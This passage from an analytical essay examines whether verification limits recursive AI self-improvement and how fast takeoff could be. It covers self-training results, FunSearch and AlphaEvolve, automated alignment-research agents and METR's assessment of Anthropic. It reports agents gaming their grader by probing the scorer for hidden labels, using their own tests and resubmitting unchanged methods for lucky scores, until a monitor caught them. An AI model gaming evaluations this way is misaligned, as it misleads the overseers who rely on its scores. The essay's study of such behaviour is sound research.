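A defender of the strong form can reply that these models do judge their answers, but not in a separate step. Truncation discards the tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which amounts to judging them. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe the surviving tokens as ones the model "has already judged worth keeping".

This defence can become true by definition. For any change to a model, give each answer the weight

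w = new probability / old probability

The new model is then the old one reweighted by w, and

J(new model) − J(old model) = covariance of w with answer quality, under the old model

If training raises the share of right answers to 17 × 24 from 40% to 64%, right answers have a weight w of 1.6 and wrong ones 0.6. The covariance between weight and correctness is then 0.24, which equals the gain. The equation holds for every improvement, including one from fine-tuning on a human-written textbook, so if w counts as the model's judgement, no experiment could show a model improving without judging well.

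Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system taking part in making a better version of itself, "where 'better' is defined by some evaluator". An evaluator is always needed to measure improvement, but it need not play any part in the training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the benchmark's tests measured the gain, but no program checked the training data.

The defence is testable if its supporters name the judge before training and measure how much it improves the answers on its own. For Zhang and colleagues' models, the judge would be truncation, which anyone can apply without training. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 42.4% with truncation. Tuning the temperature as well added only 1.1 points, while training added 12.9. In the experiment at temperature 2, the sampling settings made unlikely tokens more common, which is the opposite of what the defence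 requires, and the model still improved.

The same test supports the defence for sharpening, because Huang and colleagues found that selecting answers by their probability raised accuracy before any training.

If improvement requires a judge, then in training with privileged information the judge would be the teacher. But replacing the teacher's solution with one to a different problem made no difference, and Adhinarta and colleagues cite a study in which such teachers could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so the judge in that case would have to be the model's own habits. Someone defending this view would need to predict from those habits which versions of a model will improve. The swings Mao and colleagues found between versions of a single model suggest this would be difficult.

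The strong form is therefore false for single rounds of training, but it may hold for improvement over many rounds. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated unfiltered self-distillation for five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. With ordinary sampling settings, pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 41.5%, but pass@64 fell from 72.0% to 70.4%. The average number of structurally different correct programs in 64 attempts at a problem fell from 12.8 to 8.5. With settings like those of Zhang and colleagues, pass@1 fell by 1.85 points, though Long and colleagues, unlike Zhang's group, did not adjust the temperature at test time. They ran each version only once.

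*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports that gains built on one another from round to round when a strict execution check filtered the programs. The gain also grew roughly in proportion to the share of accepted programs that were correct, as that share ranged from 25% to 100%.

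## Checking the results of automated AI research

In the experiments so far, people designed the training methods. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would also do the research that produces the next model. The systems that do this work are agents, which are models that act in a loop with tools such as a code editor. An agent may produce an algorithm, a training method or a whole paper, and something still has to separate the good results from the bad.

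As an example, take a project on whether a model gets better at arithmetic by training on its own filtered answers.

| Step | In the example | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding to study arithmetic and self-training at all | None at the time | Everything |
| Designing the experiment | Picking models, test problems and comparisons | Review of the plan | Flaws the reviewer does not recognise |
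| Writing the code | Programs that sample, filter and train | Running them against tests | Errors that no test covers |
| Running the experiment | Training the models and scoring them | Unseen test problems, repeated runs | Leaked answers, a badly chosen score |
| Interpreting the result | Deciding whether reasoning or only formatting improved | Expert review, further experiments | Plausible explanations that nobody tests |

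Agents have had their clearest successes where people handled the first two steps and reduced the rest to a score.

### Programs with an exact score

Google DeepMind's FunSearch pairs a language model that writes programs with a program that scores them. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe how the system puts two high-scoring programs from a database into a prompt, and the model writes a new version. If the new program runs and gives a valid result, it enters the database with its score. The model's parameters never change, so all the progress accumulates in the database.

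One problem given to FunSearch was to find large cap sets, which are sets of vectors with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different vectors sum to zero, counting modulo 3. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 vectors, and far too many possible sets to search one by one. Checking a set is easy, because for any two vectors there is exactly one third vector that would complete a zero sum. A program can check a set of 512 vectors by looking at only 130,816 pairs. FunSearch found a cap set of this size, larger than any known before in eight dimensions. Its results took on the order of a million samples, but because the check is exact, the failures wasted only computation. The set itself proves that a cap set of that size exists, so this result needs no interpretation.

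People chose the problem and wrote the scoring function and most of the program. The model rewrote only the function that decides which vector to try next.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, applies the approach to larger programs, including some that Google uses to build AI. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. It also proposed a circuit change for a Google AI chip, and the change had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly. Google Cloud reports that better scheduling in data centres recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had also reduced the data that the company's Spanner database writes to storage per request by 20%.

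These are the company's own figures, but they describe a real case of AI output speeding up AI development. They also show that the gain from one round of self-improvement can be small. Speeding up the routine by 23% cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the routine took up about 5% of that time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved only about 5%.

The user usually supplies the scoring function, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, and writing a good one is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) warns that a weak test suite can produce an apparently perfect score. Mathematicians still have to turn a pattern in the test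 cases into a general theorem, according to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026).

### Agents that look for training methods

A training method is harder to score than a cap set, because its value depends on whether it works on other models and data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies, and the score was the performance gap recovered:

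PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with true labels, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. People had built the datasets and given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

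The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. An agent could change one prediction, resubmit, and learn the true label from whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. On a programming task, they ran the code against their own tests instead of learning from the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the company detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

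The same summary reports that, on other data, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The 0.97 is therefore good evidence that agents can optimise a score for two small models and one dataset, but weak evidence that they found a generally better method.

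Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made the grading harder to game. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, people chose three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect score that it closed, calculated in the same way as the relative gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply if a method neglects one benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the distance on three benchmarks gets 32%, whereas an ordinary average would give 55%. The grading program disqualified any method that clearly reduced general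 knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. A model also read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that agents had optimised on a single benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of the checks mattered. The small model's own outputs served as training data in 74% of the methods, which made these a form of self-training. The benchmarks evaluated each method as a whole rather than individual answers.

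Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test or revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. In a separate comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own. Human ideas therefore added little once people had chosen the problems and built the tests.

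A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In the experiment closest to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap on an audit that simulates difficult conversations. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, the early version had already received some of that training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%. A fairer comparison would use tests that neither model's training had targeted.

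*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no reliable score. In those areas, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Repeating the check would not reveal these errors, just as rerunning a verifier that always accepts 308 as the answer to 17 × 24 would not reveal its mistake.

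### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tables was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

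The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then wrote papers about the negative results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

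The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In up to fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts found later. On the paper about tables, it wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The agent added caveats but kept its approach, and the human expert later objected that a few failed signals could not show that no useful signal existed. Each agent finished with more than half of its budget for model use left.

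Kirgis and colleagues see a generator–verifier gap here, and suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. They note that they cannot establish the reviewer's accuracy, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. The matching criticisms are better evidence of accuracy than the verdicts, since such a reviewer would be unlikely to find the same faults as the experts. Still, the AI reviewer listed the serious faults among many minor ones, which may be one reason the agents did not act on them.

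None of the drafts was good enough to keep, so even an excellent reviewer could not have selected a good paper from them. The agents would have had to change direction in response to criticism. In Wu and Raghunathan's mathematics experiments, a model improved by practising revision after comments, but the training used an answer key to decide which revisions to reward, and nobody has an equivalent key for open-ended research.

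The test covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on the question about tables, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The results date from mid-2026, and the researchers plan to test newer models.

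### Judging a plan before the experiment

An agent that could recognise a flawed plan could avoid running it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, another leading AI conference. Each proposal keeps the paper's hypothesis and experimental plan but omits the results. Ho and colleagues used the conference reviewers' soundness scores to label 641 proposals sound and 458 flawed, leaving out papers with middling scores or strong disagreement among reviewers.

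With an ordinary prompt, twelve models accepted an average of 74.0% of the flawed proposals. A strict prompt, which told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, cut this to 19.9%, but the models then accepted only 36.2% of the sound ones. The table shows how much each judge would improve a pool of proposals that was 58% sound at the start, based on these acceptance rates.

| Judge | Sound proposals accepted | Flawed proposals accepted | Accepted proposals that are sound |
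|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary prompt | 99.4% | 98.0% | 59% |
| Average of twelve models, ordinary prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 74.6% | 35.4% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 0% | 0% | None accepted |
| Average of twelve models, strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 66.4% | 27.8% | 77% |

The strict prompt is the better filter on average, although it rejects most of the sound proposals. Losing them is a serious problem for an agent with few good ideas, but not for one that can easily generate more. The best judges in the table give a useful gap of 17 to 19 points, but about a quarter of what they accept is still flawed.

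Changing only the prompt turned GPT-5.4 from a fairly good judge into one that rejected everything. The AI reviewer in the test by Kirgis and colleagues could likewise have constantly rejected work partly because it was instructed to act as a qualified referee.

The answer key is imperfect because the conference reviewers had seen the full papers with their results, so some "flawed" proposals may have looked reasonable as plans. When machine-learning researchers labelled 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, the models accepted 64.8% of the flawed ones on average, which is lower but still high. Newer models may do better, since most of the twelve were at least a generation old by late 2026.

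### Judging directions and thinking of them

In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues argue that weak verification only partly explains why people at AI companies still choose most research directions. Judging whether a proposed direction is sound and worth the resources is a form of verification, and SoundnessBench measures part of it, but thinking of directions and noticing when a question is no longer worth asking are not verification. An agent could earn its score honestly, try varied ideas and make steady progress while working on a benchmark that no longer matters. The survey calls this frame lock-in. It is hard to detect from inside a research loop because none of the measures the loop tracks test whether the question is still worth asking.

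None of the experiments above tests whether agents can choose questions, because people picked the cap set problem, the ten faults and the two conference papers. Thinking of approaches to a given question was not the agents' main weakness. The original authors found the hypotheses in Kirgis and colleagues' test reasonable, and the agents working on the ten faults did as well without human ideas as with them.

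Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas will work. That is plausible where every experiment returns a reliable score, as in Anthropic's own tests. An agent could also generate thousands of questions and have a judge select the best, which would weaken the survey's distinction. But the judge could choose only from the agent's questions, and it would need a standard for which questions are worth asking. SoundnessBench does not provide that standard because it deliberately excludes novelty and importance, and a sound plan can answer a question of no interest. Other researchers eventually check a result by building on it or ignoring it, but this can take years.

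## Verification limits and the speed of takeoff

In the experiments on automated research, agents did the engineering quickly, but people still chose the problems, wrote the tests and reviewed the results. Takeoff is the period of rapid AI progress that recursive self-improvement might cause. Its speed depends partly on how much faster research becomes overall when only some of its steps speed up.

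### When checking sets the pace

Suppose a research team spends 80% of its time producing work, such as code and experiments, and 20% checking it. If AI makes production s times faster and checking takes as long as before, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

If a team spends 80% of its time on production and 20% on checking, making production ten times faster cuts the total time to 28% of what it was, so the team works 3.6 times as fast. Even if production were instant, checking would still take 20% of the original time, so the team could never work more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It also explains why AlphaEvolve's faster routine cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

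After the tenfold speed-up, checking takes 71% of the remaining time. Making production another ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8, while doubling the speed of checking would raise it to 5.6. Under these assumptions, if a company's agents already write code quickly, it gains more from faster review than from faster coding.

The 20% is only illustrative, and the maximum speedup depends heavily on it. If checking takes 10% of the time, the maximum is tenfold, and if it takes 40%, the maximum is 2.5-fold. Checking includes both the time a person spends weighing the evidence and the time a computer spends running the experiment that supplies it. A better automated judge can shorten the weighing and may make some experiments unnecessary, but the remaining experiments still take as long as the hardware requires. Part of the limit on verification is therefore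 a limit on computing power.

### How the ceiling could give way

Developers can also automate checking. If checking and production both become ten times faster, the whole process does too. But errors that a fast check misses do more damage in research than in a single task, because later work builds on earlier results. In Ho and colleagues' test of research plans, 77% of the plans that the best judge accepted were sound. If research results were equally reliable and their errors independent, all five results in a chain would be sound only 27% of the time.

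The formula also assumes that every piece of work needs a fixed amount of checking. In practice, a team can sometimes use extra production in place of checking. Agents can write more tests, solve the same problem three times and compare the answers, or run a small experiment instead of debating a design. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a formula such as

output = production^0.8 × checking^0.2

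With this formula, the team does best to keep spending 80% of its time on production, and its output grows by a factor of s^0.8, with no upper limit as s increases.

| Speed-up of production | Fixed checking | Fixed checking, but twice as fast | Production can replace checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |

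The two assumptions give almost the same result when production is twice as fast but very different results when it is a hundred times as fast, so measurements of modest speed-ups provide little evidence about which one is right. Majority voting replaces a better judge with more production on a small scale, and it fails on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Extra production can make up for scarce checking only if it exposes errors that the first attempt missed.

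### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides figures for a rough test of the fixed-checking assumption. It reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If checking had taken 20% of their time and each line had needed as much checking as before, the amount of code could have risen at most fivefold. Either engineers now spend less time checking each line, or work other than coding used to take less than an eighth of their time, or the new lines are worth less than the old ones.

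Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assumes that new lines of code are worth as much as old ones. He argues that coding agents alone then make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he considered. A comment on his note explains why a strict bottleneck does not fit the figures. If researchers had been spending half their time on work other than coding, and that work could not speed up, they could at most double their code output by dividing their time well, but the figures show a larger increase.

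The formula that lets production replace checking gives a similar estimate. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. But if the new code uses twice as many lines for the same job, the useful increase is only fourfold and research output doubles. The conclusion depends on the quality of the code, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

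Human review can lower such figures considerably. According to METR's *Notes*, an index of its informal research, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that recent agents wrote and that passed the tests of a well-known programming benchmark. Counting changes that pass the tests would therefore overstate usable output by a factor of about two. This discount does not apply directly to Anthropic's count, which covers code the company had already merged. But reviewers with eight times as much code to read may be less strict about what they merge.

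### The case for a fast takeoff

The best argument for a fast takeoff is that although many tasks are hard to check, AI research is one of the easier ones. Transformer describes the sequence that its proponents expect. AI first automates research on AI software, where tests give quick results and the experts work in the same building. It then uses its own synthetic data to develop a learning method as efficient as a person's, which needs little human data to learn other fields. In this account, AI can transform the world less than a year after it starts to automate its own improvement.

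The efficient learning method matters most for verification. Reinforcement learning now takes so many graded attempts, more than 100 million for Beam, that the grader has to be a program or a model. If a learner needed only a hundred attempts, a human expert could grade them, and a shortage of automatic checks would matter much less. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expects AI to find such methods quickly because human learning shows that they are possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. Davidson also expects money to solve data shortages. AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and he told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way".

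The weak point is the step from automated programming to a new learning method. This step is easier to check than most science, because tests can show that a program runs and that one method beats another on a benchmark. The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment found methods that scored far above human ones, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers tried a leading method on a production model. Showing that a learning method works broadly requires equally broad tests, which take time and computing power.

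Others forecast a fast takeoff from current trends. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that bottlenecks or mistaken estimates could prove it wrong. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead research there by mid-2027 and plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year. However, the trend tracks who does the work, and AI could lead most projects while each still had to wait for a person to approve the result.

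### The case for a slower one

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) writes that for a runaway loop, models must be able to keep improving themselves, each improvement must lead to a larger one, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects models to become central to their own development without meeting these conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

In Lambert's argument, the verification problem is that a score can differ from what it is meant to measure. Agents can already lower a model's error on a test set, but lower error does not always make a model more useful to people. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging other abilities. He thinks that agents do well on a single measure, but that balancing many measures is a different skill,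 which the best researchers have.

The experiments on ten model faults weaken this point somewhat, because the agents succeeded on several benchmarks at once. But people chose what to measure, and a product used by millions has far more requirements than a handful of benchmarks covers.

Lambert's other main reason, which has little to do with verification, is the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, and pointed out that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. The analogy is weak evidence, because patents are a poor measure of how fast a field built on software can advance. The general point is stronger, since a self-improvement loop can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last, even when every check is instant and perfect.

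A shortage of data involves both verification and other limits. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, told Transformer that AI research depends on many skills, such as running large computing clusters and choosing promising questions, and that no one has written down the knowledge behind them. He gives the example of every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He thinks this would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use the new data would take even longer. Such delays could stretch a takeoff over several more years.

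Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. Each environment consists of a task and a reward, so it includes a verifier. Some of them train models to resist hidden instructions in the text they read, and writing those tasks requires experts in such attacks. McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", and that building environments too quickly produces "slop". If he is right, part of the data shortage is a shortage of people who can write good checks. Davidson could reply that a model that learns efficiently would need far fewer environments, so the disagreement is about how soon such a model will exist.

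The futurist Ramez Naam, in an essay for the blog Noahpinion, expects superhuman AI soon in fields where a program can check the answer, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. He does not expect this ability to spread automatically to other fields. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

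In the simplest model of such a loop, each gain in ability causes a further gain r times as large, and the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The loop sustains itself when r, the size of each gain relative to the previous one, reaches 1. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak for that, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11–25% to the original gain. If r is 0.9, the total gain is ten times the original, and at 1 it has no limit. A moderate error in the estimate would matter little, but the loop could eventually cross the threshold if it strengthened as models took over more of the research. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the field needs better data.

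His evidence on research tasks comes from OpenAI, whose models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR's programming tasks of about three hours. *AI 2027* had forecast 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times OpenAI's figure.

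Naam notes that these are different kinds of task. Staff may also assign harder work as models improve, so the success rate can stay flat despite progress. Still, the figures show how much checking contributes. If a model succeeds at each task 86% of the time and failures are independent, it completes 20 tasks in a row only 5% of the time. If something catches every failure and the model can retry, it finishes all 20 in about 23 attempts on average. At OpenAI, people still catch some of the failures. A reliable automated reviewer could make a 15-minute model useful for much longer projects, even if the model itself never improved.

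### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on current speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the work while preparing to sell its shares to the public. METR takes no payment for such assessments, but the companies it studies give it access and free use of their models. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 people.

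METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

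The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods, and 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

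The higher figure also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's published document on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR says the figure rose to 1.9 because of newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two numbers therefore do not show that progress sped up between the reports.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and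 attributed it to reasoning models, which gain much of their skill from training with verifiable rewards.

Statements by staff are even harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. It has doubts even about the median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in a separate survey of 349 technical workers, listed in its *Featured Research*. If the figure of 12 were accurate, something other than the employees' own work would have to be limiting the company's gain to a doubling. Computing power for experiments would be an obvious candidate.

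METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data. This counts against the slower view, particularly the part based on a data shortage. However, METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times and it is not confident in the conclusion. METR does not list checking as a separate limit, though a shortage of good checks written by people could count as a data shortage.

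The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. METR is also unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader tasks with less precise goals. The index would therefore show a doubling even if Anthropic were improving twice as fast in programming and mathematics but much more slowly in choosing research questions. But METR may also have underestimated the pace, because some growth rates have recently risen further and the index has sometimes lagged behind practical usefulness.

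METR was also surprised by its result, which makes a biased reading of the evidence somewhat less likely. It had expected diminishing returns and dependence on computing power to make a clear acceleration difficult without a remarkable increase in other inputs. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and rarely contributes fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The result is a large gain from assistance, so it does not meet Lambert's first condition, a loop that runs without people.

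Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, and said that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that its own researchers interpret differently.

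An earlier disagreement shows how much wording can matter. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic publicly called its research speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's figure and Anthropic's private estimate are nearly identical, but a reader of the public statement would have thought the company was further from a doubling than it was.

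### Observations that would separate the views

A doubling of research speed is consistent with both views. In the 80/20 example, research becomes twice as fast if checking stays fixed and production speeds up 2.7 times, or if production can replace checking and speeds up 2.4 times. The two cases differ in how researchers spend their time. Checking would rise from 20% to 40% of their time if it stayed fixed, but would remain at 20% with substitution. A company could measure this now by recording how long finished code and results wait for review and how many hours people spend reviewing them.

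Companies could also test which shortage matters most by relieving one at a time. If extra reviewers or better automated review help them finish research faster and extra computing power does not, checking is the limit. If only extra computing power helps, better automated review will not cause a fast takeoff. If Lambert's complexity brake holds, neither will help much for long.

Progress on tasks without a reliable score would most directly test the role of verification. If agents improved at these tasks as quickly as at programming, for example by producing papers that experts accept and then build on, that would be strong evidence that scarce verification is not holding research back. If programming scores kept accelerating while the quality of research questions and papers improved at its old pace, that would support the argument for a verification limit.

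Another test is the length of research tasks that models complete without help. If OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes grew to days on a comparable mix of tasks, Naam's main evidence would disappear. If it stayed flat while benchmark scores rose, benchmark-based forecasts would look increasingly unreliable.

None of these measurements alone would show whether progress can run away. Runaway progress requires AI's own contributions to keep raising the rate of improvement from one generation of models to the next, after allowing for growth in computing power and staff. A single doubling of the pace, followed by a steady rate, would fit Lambert's expectation of rapid but roughly linear progress. Naam's estimate of a weak feedback loop would be very hard to reconcile with a pace that doubled again within a year, and again after that, without faster growth in computing power.
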